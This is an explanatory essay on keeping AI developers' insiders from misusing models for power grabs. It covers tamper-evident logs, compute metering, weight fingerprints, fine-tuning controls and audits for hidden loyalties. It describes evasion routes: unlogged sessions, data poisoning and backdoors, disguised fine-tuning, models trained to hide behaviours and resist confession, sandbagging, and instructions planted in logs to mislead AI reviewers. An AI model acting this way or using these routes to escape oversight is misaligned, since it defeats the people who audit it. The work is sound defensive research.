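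The European Union's AI Act will require some automatic logging in systems it classes as high-risk, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI in certain products. But as Zhao points out, the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. It also does not require cryptographic protection.

### Hash chains

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any piece of data into a short number, called a hash, which serves as the data's fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number, however long the data is. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

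Hashing each log entry separately would not achieve much, because an operator who changes an entry can replace its hash too, or delete both. A *hash chain* prevents this by feeding the previous hash into each new one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

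Here is a short log from an imaginary AI company, with invented four-character hashes. Entry 2 originally recorded that the chief executive ran a guardrail-free model without approval. He later changed "no approval" to "approved by Ortiz".

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:10, Lee, public model, approved by Ortiz | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | Monday 23:40, chief executive, guardrail-free model, no approval | 9a07 | d352 |
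| 3 | Tuesday 08:15, Shah, public model, approved by Lee | 61fb | 07ae |
| 4 | Tuesday 10:30, Lee, fine-tuning run, approved by Shah | e2d8 | b91c |

If he changes only the words, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets d352 where the log has 9a07. If he replaces that hash as well, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash, 61fb, was calculated from 9a07. He has to recalculate every hash to the end, and the log then ends with b91c. An auditor who wrote down e2d8 on Tuesday will see that the log has changed.

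If nobody outside the company wrote down e2d8, the new log shows no sign of the change. A computer can recalculate the hashes for 100,000 entries in a few seconds, so the chain gives no protection against an operator who holds every copy. *BioFirewall*, a 2026 design for screening AI-assisted work in biology, has this weakness because one administrator controls both its hash-chained log and the software that checks it. An operator can also cut entries off the end, since the first 50 entries of a valid chain are themselves a valid chain. The auditor therefore needs the number of entries as well as the last hash.

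### Merkle trees and outside fingerprints

To confirm one session among a million, an auditor has to work through a chain entry by entry. A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker. With eight entries, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, and repeats the pairing to get two and then one. This last hash, called the *root*, serves as the fingerprint of the whole log.

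To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and checks that she reaches the root she already holds. She doesn't have to see any other entry. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs a proof of 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

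The same tree lets her check that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose she saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator gives her the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She joins it to her saved root, hashes the pair, and should get the new root. If the operator has since changed entry 2, the first half of the tree has a different hash and the check fails. When the sizes are not powers of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but about 20 are still enough for a million entries.

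The operator could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version would pass every test on its own, so auditors have to compare their roots with each other or with one that everyone can see.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these layers on a log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted events at ten places, and a chain alone caught the changes at every place except the last event, which had no later entry to check it against. Adding a Merkle tree for each batch of 100 events caught those changes too. Only a root stored externally exposed a second version of the log.

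Outsiders that could hold the root include an auditor, a commercial timestamping service, and a public log that many people copy. Bindschaedler and colleagues write theirs to a public blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. They estimated that recording a root after every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap blockchain network and nearly $6,900 on the main Ethereum network. They recommend a blockchain only where the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral record-holder. Print is an older method, which the company Surety began using in the 1990s to publish hashes of its customers' records in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*.

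The best holder for the log's root hashes depends on whom the log should restrain. An outside auditor is adequate against a company executive who can't dismiss her. A head of government may be able to pressure a domestic auditor, so several holders in different countries would be safer. Publishing a root hash reveals nothing useful about the entries. An operator can rewrite any entries whose root hash he has not yet lodged, so the hashes should arrive on a fixed schedule, which also makes a missing one a warning sign.

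A root cannot restore a log that the operator has destroyed. It proves that a log existed, which might count against the operator in court, but an investigator needs the contents. An outsider should therefore also hold an encrypted copy of the log.

### What the 2026 systems achieve

These mechanisms take little time or storage. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports that recording an event in a hash chain took about 22 microseconds, and verifying a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system. A single step by an AI system typically takes at least tens of milliseconds, so users would not notice the added delay.

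The evidence that these systems work is thinner. AuditWeave's verifier caught all 2,000 alterations Nakrani made to test logs, but this mostly confirms that the code is correct, since the mathematics already guarantees the result. Nakrani assumes that the software records events honestly, and leaves to future work the step of giving the last hash to an outsider. Agent Flight Recorder is a prototype of about 1,500 lines, tested mostly on artificial workloads. The only real agent traces came from five coding tasks and contained 38 events. Ojewale and colleagues released a small library as a proof of concept and did not measure its overhead. The library records technical events automatically, but managers enter approvals and waivers by hand.

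A well-organised record also makes an investigation faster. In one of Bindschaedler and colleagues' simulated incidents, a keyword search of an ordinary log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the relevant entry. The structured log's designers wrote both the incident and the questions, so a real investigator might do less well.

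None of these three logs can show that the model named in an entry is the one that answered. An executive could give an army a model with a secret loyalty while the log named the version inspectors had examined. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a commercial version of this problem, in which a provider charges for a large model and secretly runs a cheaper one.

The provider first publishes a hash that commits it to a particular model. To write each *token*, a word or part of a word, a language model scores the possible tokens and picks one. The provider saves data on these scores for each request and gives the user a hash of the data. An auditor sends requests while posing as an ordinary customer, then reveals who she is and demands proof that the committed model answered them. The provider runs the requests again on that model at full precision, using the same tokens,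 and measures how far the original scores were from the new ones. A different model causes much larger differences than rounding errors do.

In tests on open models, a single check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model, depending on the model and the questions. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the right model running at lower precision, but many checks together would expose a provider who did this routinely. IMMACULATE slowed ordinary service by 1% or less. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the request, which is practical because so few requests need one. IMMACULATE is a prototype, and it produced its proofs in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor, so an auditor has to trust the hardware's maker.

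Guo and colleagues assume a provider who wants to save money and cheats on at least 10% of requests. Someone planning a power grab might instead accept extra cost to alter the model for only one ministry, and an auditor posing as an ordinary customer would never see the altered version. Guo and colleagues also did not test a copy of the right model with a little extra fine-tuning, whose scores might be very close to the original's on most requests. And the check cannot reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the provider committed to it, so the value of a published fingerprint depends on how well the model was inspected.

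### Sessions that nobody recorded

The biggest weakness of any log is that some sessions may never be recorded. An executive can hide his use of a model without breaking a hash chain, by running the weights on a machine that lacks the logging software or by having an engineer switch the software off for an evening. *Log completeness* means that everything that should have been recorded was recorded, and cryptography does not provide it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that their system does not try to guarantee completeness.

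Zhao proves the point by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both, so nobody can tell from it which history happened, however many signatures and outside fingerprints it has. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log they kept outside that software flagged all 28.

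The remedy is a second record kept by someone else. Zhao suggests recording actions at a gateway, a computer that every relevant action has to pass through and that the audited team does not control. An auditor then compares this record with the team's log, looking for actions missing from the log and for log entries that match no action. A developer that rents its machines may already have a rough second record in the cloud company's bills.

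Auditors often check only a sample of sessions, and their chance of finding an omission depends on how many sessions are missing. Suppose an auditor has an independent list of a million sessions, picks 300 at random and looks for each one in the developer's log. If the log omits 1% of sessions, the chance that she finds at least one omission is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it omits a single session, her chance is 300 in a million, or 0.03%. To have a 95% chance of finding that one session, she would have to check 950,000 of them.

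Sampling is therefore a good way to find careless logging, but it is very unlikely to catch a careful plotter, who might need only one unrecorded session for a planned fine-tuning run. The auditor can improve her odds by concentrating on dangerous uses. If 1,000 of the million sessions involved guardrail-free models and the missing session was among them, checking 300 of those would find it 30% of the time. Better still, a computer can compare the entire log with the independent list. All these checks depend on that list, because sampling entries from the log cannot reveal sessions missing from it.

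### Comparing the log with metered computing power

An executive may be able to bypass a gateway, but he still needs chips and electricity. Auditors could measure how much computing a data centre did and subtract the amount recorded in the log. A large remainder would mean that the log is incomplete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method, called *compute accounting*, as a way to check for secret training runs. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), auditors could put electricity meters on the units that supply power to each server and protect the meters with seals and cameras.

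For example, 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the log accounts for 200,000 of those and the meters show that chips were idle for another 10,000, then 30,000 are unexplained. Somebody should have to explain that gap, which is equivalent to 1,250 chips running all day.

Small amounts are much harder to find. An error of 1% in the accounts would be 2,400 chip-hours, enough to run 100 chips all day unnoticed. A plotter who ran a model on eight chips for ten hours would use 80 chip-hours, or about 0.03% of the total. Compute accounting is therefore more promising for detecting a big secret training run than for detecting someone asking a model for advice on a coup.

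An operator can also exploit the conversion between chip-hours and useful work. Chips never reach their theoretical top speed. If auditors assume that the chips run at 35% of that speed when they really run at 45%, the logged work takes 22% less time than the auditors expect, and the operator can secretly use the time left over. Some legitimate methods also repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that would need 10²⁵ operations without repetition might use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could claim to have repeated calculations when he had done something else. Auditors can limit this by rerunning parts of the declared work.

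A meter can also help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He then taught a detector to recognise two permitted states, an idle chip and a small language model answering requests. Although it was given no examples of training, the detector caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

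Those results are impressive for one chip and a small model, but the method has two gaps that matter here. One is that the operator may be able to corrupt the recordings of permitted work that the detector relies on. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one kind of disguised training it had previously caught. It raised no extra false alarms and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Auditors would have to supervise the recording of permitted work closely.

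The more serious gap is that answering requests counts as permitted work. An executive's unlogged session with a guardrail-free model would produce much the same sensor readings as a customer's logged one. A meter could reveal the session if it ran on a chip that the log listed as idle, but probably not if it ran on a busy one. Meters also can't help with chips that the auditors don't know about, such as those in a ministry's own data centre running a copy of the weights.

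It would be better to stop the model from running without the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest putting the gateway in secure hardware, though they have not built this. The hardware would sign a statement of which software it is running, so that an outsider could confirm that nobody has altered the software. The decrypted weights would also have to be unavailable anywhere else, which again depends on who controls the keys.

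### Who reads the log

A complete log is no use if nobody reads it. If a company recorded a million sessions a day, reading them for one minute each would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. Ojewale and colleagues expect logs on this scale to need software that summarises them and finds anomalies.

Developers are likely to give AI much of the work of reviewing these records. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for insider threats. Anthropic also says it aims to prevent dangerous use of its models within the company. An AI reviewer can read every entry and notice when several harmless-looking requests from different accounts together serve a harmful purpose.

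But an AI reviewer, like other AI monitors, reports a plot only if it is inclined to. It also reads text the suspect wrote, which could include instructions to classify the session as routine.

Using a different developer's model to read the logs is a substantial improvement, because an executive who can retrain his own company's models usually can't retrain a rival's. The developer will not want a rival to read its logs, but an auditor could run the rival's model on machines that send nothing back to the rival. The protection is still incomplete, because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the same trick may fool both models, and a government might pressure both companies at once.

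People should therefore read some of the log whatever the AI reviewer concludes. Certain sessions, such as any use of a guardrail-free model by a senior executive, should always go to a person, and the AI reviewer should have no power to prevent this. People should also read a random sample of the sessions it cleared. As in the search for omissions, a sample would reveal a reviewer that often misses things but probably not one that ignores one person's misuse. Planting suspicious sessions under the names of particular executives would test for that. The people who read the results need to be outside those executives' control, or reports of misuse will go to the person responsible for it.

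### Privacy, secrecy and storage

Storage is the smallest cost. At 512 bytes per event, a billion events take up about half a terabyte, although the full text of requests and answers needs much more. IMMACULATE needs up to about a kilobyte per token for the largest open models, or a megabyte for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Guo and colleagues would let the provider delete this data after a deadline if nobody asked for an audit. That is reasonable for billing disputes but less so for plots that are discovered years later.

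The loss of privacy is a much greater drawback. People ask AI models about their illnesses, their legal troubles and their employers. With a full record of those conversations, the kind of leader the log is meant to restrain could search for officers who had asked whether an order was lawful, or for journalists and their sources. Ojewale and colleagues warn that logs should not be used to justify monitoring workers or users. They recommend storing facts about a session instead of its text where possible, and recording every access to the log.

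The detailed log could cover only the few kinds of use most likely to figure in a power grab, including the use of guardrail-free or unreleased models, fine-tuning, and work for the military and senior officials. Hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations could then stay out of the log. Some plotters would use the ordinary service instead, but they would have a weaker model with its filters on.

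Encryption can limit access to the records that remain. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read nothing else. But all the keys for a batch come from one batch key, and a court or government that obtained it could read the whole batch. A developer could split the controlling key among several parties, such as a judge, an auditor and a civil liberties group. That would restrain a president who wanted to read everyone's conversations, unless he could coerce enough of the key holders.

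The system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes lets an operator delete old text without breaking the log. Its chain covers only hashes of the sensitive text, so the operator can erase the text and still prove that the event happened. The system records the erasure as a new entry. However, a plotter could destroy evidence by waiting until the text is due for deletion, which is a reason to keep records of the most dangerous uses longer. A supplier's contract may also forbid it to keep a customer's data at all.

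Companies and armies will object that logs reveal secrets. Outsiders can hold cryptographic fingerprints of the logs without learning what they contain, but someone eventually has to read the entries. For military work, the readers must be inspectors with security clearances, and the government under suspicion may grant those clearances. Whether the law treats these logs as official records affects who can demand to see them.

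### When exposure comes too late

A log cannot stop a power grab by itself, so its value depends on how soon people read it. Weekly review would have been too slow to help against Yoon's martial law. Reviewers would have much more time to catch a secret loyalty that takes months to spread through several generations of models. Logs can also deter people, but how much depends on the person. A company executive may hold back because he could go to prison if the record were used against him. A president who expects to control the prosecutors after a coup has less to fear.

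A developer could also use the log to delay a plotter. The machines would not start a sensitive job until an outside holder had confirmed receipt of the log entry describing it, and the holder could wait an hour before confirming entries for the riskiest jobs. However, an outage at the holder would also stop legitimate work, and executives would soon ask for an emergency exception.

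## Limiting who can alter a model

Reviewers can find a chief executive's request for help with a takeover in a model's logs. But if he instead alters the model to serve him, the logs may look entirely normal, because the requests come from customers, officials and soldiers who do not know about the change.

Altering a model gives a person far more power than querying it for one answer at a time. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its refusals or add a secret loyalty, and every copy of the altered model will behave the same way. The change can also spread to later models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt the next generation of models through its training data, its simulated training tasks, its tests or the AI systems that grade its work.

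Altering a model may take very little material. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from tampering, cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of several sizes a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, such as a phrase. A secret loyalty can demand much more of the model, which may have to work out for itself what would help the person it serves. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models are not capable of the most sophisticated kind, in which the model schemes for someone all the time without any trigger, but that models may be in the near future.

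### From raw data to release

Developers build a model in stages, and different people can alter it at each one. *Separation of duties* means dividing a process among people so that none of them can complete it alone. One team might assemble the data, another run the training, a third test the model and a fourth release it. Forethought wants different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI can do all the work.

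Much of the training data comes from the public web, so anyone who can post a web page might influence the model. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this in 2025 by putting malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then get around its safety guardrails. Outsiders can't be sure that their text will get past the developer's filters. An employee who can edit the dataset after filtering has a much easier task, so the developer should require several people to approve any edit and keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite. It should also log the source of each document and which model wrote any AI-generated text. Planting known bad samples would show whether someone had weakened the filters.

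Even excellent filters let some poisoned text through. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. The 250 poisoned documents contain about 287,000 tokens. For that much to survive the filter, an attacker would have to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only about 0.0003% of the training data.

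In *pre-training*, the model learns from this data by adjusting its weights in many small steps. The engineers who run the job could change the code, the data or the weights. Several people should review the code before it runs, and only the training job should be able to write to where the weights are stored. Crude tampering with the weights is easy to notice because it makes the model's errors jump, and developers regularly save copies of the weights and measure those errors. A subtle change to the data or code causes no such jump. Repeating the run and comparing the results would help auditors, but training rarely produces exactly the same weights twice.

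A record of every training step would help, but it would be very large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so saving it after each of 100,000 steps would require 200 petabytes, not counting the other data an auditor would want.

Fine-tuning then shapes the model's behaviour, and it probably gives insiders their best opportunity to alter the model. The data is mostly private, so outsiders usually can't reach it, but an insider can study the filters and prepare data that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check this data less carefully than text from the web. Developers should log the fine-tuning data, restrict who can write to it and have several people review changes to the data and the code. A document like Claude's constitution needs the same protection, because an edit to it can change how the next model behaves.

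These controls may still fail if the poisoned data looks harmless. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, a model acting as a filter missed the poisoned examples even after researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. A human reviewer might well miss them too. If investigators later discovered a hidden behaviour, they could still use the log to look up who had added the data.

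Evaluators can let a bad model through by skipping a test or misreporting a result, even though they may have no access to its weights. They should not report to the people who trained the model. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend testing saved versions throughout training and signing the results cryptographically, so that nobody can attach a good result to a different model.

After a model is approved, someone copies its weights to the machines that serve users. Anyone who can write to those machines could swap in another model or change the instructions that the developer gives the model before each conversation. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each release and that someone independent confirm the released model is the one they approved.

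Separation of duties works well against a junior engineer, who may have direct access to the training data but controls only part of the process. It is weaker against an executive who manages all the teams involved. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Automation could weaken it further if the same AI model prepares the data, reviews the code and runs the tests.

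### Fingerprints of finished weights

Finished weights should not change, so a hash can protect them as it protects a log. The developer hashes the weights file as soon as training ends and gives the result to several parties, such as an auditor, a regulator and a major customer. Before each deployment, someone hashes the file on the serving machines and compares the two results. A computer that hashes two gigabytes a second can process a two-terabyte model in about 17 minutes.

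Suppose a developer finishes a model on Monday and gives its hash to three outsiders. On Wednesday an executive replaces the file with a version that is loyal to him. A check on Thursday shows that the hashes don't match, and he can't hide this unless he persuades all three outsiders to change their records. But if he had altered the training data a month earlier to make the model loyal to him, Monday's hash would already be the hash of a loyal model, and every later check would pass.

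A check of the main file alone can also miss an alteration. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added alongside the original ones. Someone could add a loyalty this way without changing the main file's hash. The fingerprint should therefore cover adapters, standing instructions and the code that runs the model. Developers also compress models to serve them more cheaply, which changes the hash, so an independent party would need to repeat the compression and record a hash for each version.

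It also matters who runs the comparison. An executive who controls the serving machines could have them report the old hash while running a different model. Banerjee and Aarne would prefer a hardware-enforced channel for the check, and would repeat it periodically because someone could swap the model after deployment. They note that the check does not work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A model that kept learning from its users would have the same problem.

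### Guardrail-free models

A developer can openly create a serious danger by making a model without guardrails, and safety researchers have good reasons to want such a model. Testers can't measure a model's knowledge of biological weapons if it refuses to discuss them. Researchers also need models that will play unpleasant roles. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models with hidden behaviours on which auditors can test their methods. To create it, the researchers had a helpful-only version of Claude act out those behaviours and used the conversations as training data.

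Guardrail-free models are not always good at this work. According to *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, some still refuse certain requests and others have become misaligned in broader ways. If a model still refuses some requests, testers could underestimate what it can do.

Forethought suggests three ways to limit the danger from guardrail-free models. The most thorough is not to train them at all, though testers would then have to find other ways to measure dangerous abilities. This option works only if the developer also controls fine-tuning, because an employee who can fine-tune the ordinary model might make their own guardrail-free version.

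Alternatively, the developer could keep the model behind an interface that logs every request and never releases the weights. Researchers could do most of their tests this way. But an executive could still get a complete plan for a coup before anyone read the log. Requiring joint approval could stop him, but it would also make researchers wait.

It would probably be best for the developer to combine these limits by making a guardrail-free model only for a defined set of tests, keeping it behind a logged interface, and having several people approve each project, including someone the chief executive can't dismiss. Approving whole projects instead of individual requests would spare researchers most of the delay. The developer should delete the model after the tests, although it is hard to prove that nobody kept a copy.

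### Fine-tuning as everyday research

Controls on official guardrail-free models achieve little if hundreds of employees can make unofficial ones. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* gives an informed guess that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers run their own scripts on machines with access to the weights. Such a researcher could save a copy of a model, train it to do almost anything and use it without leaving a record.

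The essay recommends that developers adopt the design of Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, for their own staff. The weights stay on a central server, where the researcher creates an adapter. She then repeatedly sends the server examples and a formula for scoring the model's output. Each time, the server calculates how the adapter should change to improve the score, and she tells it to apply the change. She can query the altered model at any time. This design supports most common training methods, and she never handles the main weights.

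Redwood Research thinks that most research at frontier companies could be done this way. The main exception is research into a model's internal workings, which needs the weights of the strongest models. Other specialists also need direct access, but they can often work with small models or early, weak versions of large ones. Even if 10% of researchers still needed the weights of powerful models, the security team could concentrate on that group.

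The interface keeps the weights in one place and records every run, but it doesn't prevent harmful ones. A researcher could disguise what she is training the model to do, and Redwood Research considers it unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this. Somebody therefore has to review the runs. If 500 researchers each started five runs a week, and two people spent half an hour reviewing each run, the reviews would take 2,500 hours a week, the time of more than 60 full-time employees.

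One proposal is to scale review with the computing power a training run uses. Software would check small runs, one person would review medium ones, and an independent group would examine the largest. This is attractive because computing power is fairly easy to meter, and large runs are rare and produce the models most people will use.

A dangerous alteration can take very little computing power. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour a particular politician, using about 60,000 conversations. If each contained 1,000 tokens, that would be 60 million tokens. The imaginary frontier model's training data contains 100 trillion tokens, more than a million times as many. Fine-tuning uses roughly as much computing power per token as pre-training, or somewhat less with an adapter, so adding a similar loyalty to that model would take less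 than a millionth of the computing power used to train it.

A rule requiring human review above 1% of the original computing power would miss such a run, and so would a threshold of 0.01%. A threshold low enough to catch it would require people to review many ordinary experiments. Installing a simple backdoor takes even less computing power; Lamerton and Roger did it with fewer than 900 examples.

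Their models were much smaller than frontier models, and a broader loyalty might take more data. But Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning is also likely to need less computing power over time. If the amount needed for a particular alteration halved every year, a run at the threshold today would use about 3% of it in five years. The developer would have to keep lowering the threshold. It would also have to add up the computing power used in all the runs since a model's last review, or a plotter could split one large run into many small ones.

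Computing power is a reasonable guide to which large training runs need the most scrutiny, but a run's small size is a poor reason to ignore it. For small runs, the developer could base the review on what happens to the altered model. Researchers could fine-tune freely in an isolated environment. The system would require a full review before the altered model could serve other people, write training data for another model or connect to other systems, because a model with a secret loyalty would have to do at least one of these things to spread it.

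Someone could still remove a model's refusals and use it in private to plan a power grab. The developer could log those conversations and limit how much computing power an unreviewed model may use. The limit would stop someone who needed to run thousands of copies for a month, but not someone who only wanted a few hours of advice.

### Testing models for hidden loyalties

If someone gets a secret loyalty past these controls, auditors may still find it by examining the model. Researchers test how well auditors can do this by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking people or AI systems to find it without telling them what it is.

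Sheshadri and colleagues describe two such exercises from 2025 with human auditors. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. The team that failed had only *black-box* access, meaning it could only converse with the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. In the other exercise, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

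For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the test many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examine a model's internal calculations did less well. On the type of model hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

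Allowing ten guesses was generous, because an auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would raise mostly false alarms, and a developer would soon stop investigating them.

Lamerton and Roger's experiment is closer to a power grab. Their models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit the chosen politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. Five standard black-box techniques never exposed it when the auditor didn't know whom the model served, even if the auditor knew what kind of situation would trigger it.

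Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts. That rate is useful because an auditor can make many attempts. A power grab also has fairly few likely beneficiaries, including the developer's executives and the head of state, so auditors could test for each by name. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyal examples with a much larger amount of ordinary data, no technique worked in more than about 3% of attempts, although the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations meant to trigger it.

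Without a short list, the search quickly becomes impractical. Testing 1,000 possible beneficiaries in 100 kinds of situation, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take two million conversations.

Examining the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate random samples of the data for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated samples was. These numbers are tiny, but even one correct warning could start an investigation. The method needs an honest record of the training data, which is another reason to log it.

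Auditors with access to a model's weights can try to make the model describe itself. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a single adapter, trained on hundreds of models with known behaviours, that made each model report its own. The researchers then attached the adapter to unfamiliar models. On AuditBench, an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their own best tool, so the improvement may be slight.

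Shenoy and colleagues also tested the disguised fine-tuning that worries Redwood Research. They trained nine models to answer harmful requests, using data that concealed its purpose, and their method identified the hidden behaviour at least once in seven of them. It worked less well on a model that had learned 52 behaviours that all served one hidden objective. The model reported 16 of the behaviours but never the objective. A real secret loyalty might similarly consist of many small favours that auditors could notice without working out whom they benefited.

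In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński gave a similar tool the training data as well as the model. The tool detected all seven hidden behaviours they tested, but seven is a small sample, and a plotter who controlled the records could give the auditor false data.

Even a much better audit could not replace the controls on training. An executive with the same tools could keep adjusting his model until it passed. In most of these experiments, the researchers also planted a narrow behaviour with a small amount of fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such a behaviour may be easier to find than one that developed more diffusely. Auditors also need the controls, because without a fingerprint they can't be sure that the model they examined is the one people will use.

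Audits are still worth doing, partly because they might catch poisoned data from the public web that passed every internal check. Suppose the controls stop 90% of attempts to add a loyalty and audits catch half. If the two fail independently, 5% of attempts succeed, compared with 50% with audits alone. An executive who can bypass the controls may also be able to influence the auditors, so the benefit of using both could be smaller.

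### Slower research and the power to approve

Banerjee and Aarne say that many of these measures would significantly reduce productivity, though they do not estimate by how much. Aggressive filters also discard good data along with bad, which makes the model less capable. Redwood Research is unsure whether a fine-tuning interface would be less efficient overall. Each training step needs extra network messages, but the server can save computing power by processing several researchers' jobs together.

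If separate teams work on different filters and none knows how the whole system works, an insider will find it harder to get around the filters. But this secrecy will also slow the teams down, may make the filters worse, and will give more power to the few people who do understand the whole system.

A more fundamental objection is that integrity controls, by preventing unauthorised changes, strengthen whoever has the authority to approve changes. If a chief executive or a ministry decides what a model should be, strict controls will ensure that the model is exactly that, and will make it as hard for a conscientious engineer to interfere as for a malicious one. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which in 2026 sought research on weight registries and training logs, warned that states could misuse them to control how developers train models.

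A government could first require developers to register their models' fingerprints and later refuse to register models whose political answers it disliked. Banerjee and Aarne recognise a related danger in official tests for political bias, because people disagree about what counts as neutral.

The objection is a good reason to divide the authority to approve changes, but not to leave models open to secret changes. A registry should only record models' fingerprints, with no power to reject a model, and copies of the registry should be held in several countries. The developer should publish the document that describes the model's intended behaviour and require approval from several independent people before anyone changes it. Engineers should be free to refuse to approve a change they think is improper, and to tell someone outside the company why. A government determined to control its developers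 could still override all of this by law, but it would have to do so publicly.

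## Limiting who can direct the strongest models, and letting outsiders check

An executive could use a model to seize power without altering it, if it is better than any model available outside his company and he can run as many copies as he likes. Controls on training don't prevent this, so a developer also needs to limit who may direct its strongest models, and outsiders need a way to check whether those limits hold.

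### Models that outsiders have not seen

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never release some of them. A company whose models speed up its own research gains an advantage over its competitors, and may not want to sell them the same help. Stix and colleagues warned that a few people could gather power this way without anyone outside the company noticing. They found that internal deployment appeared to have no governance.

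Insiders may already have a large advantage from using unreleased models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied Anthropic's research for 11 weeks in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from that study, which finished training between July and October. Employees who used the most capable one estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had estimated for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are guesses from interviews and informal polls, and such guesses can be far off. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But even a much smaller advantage would matter if only one company's staff had it.

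METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The faster models improve, the larger the lead insiders gain from any delay before release. If the pace doubles, keeping each model internal for six months gives insiders the same lead that a year's delay would have given them before.

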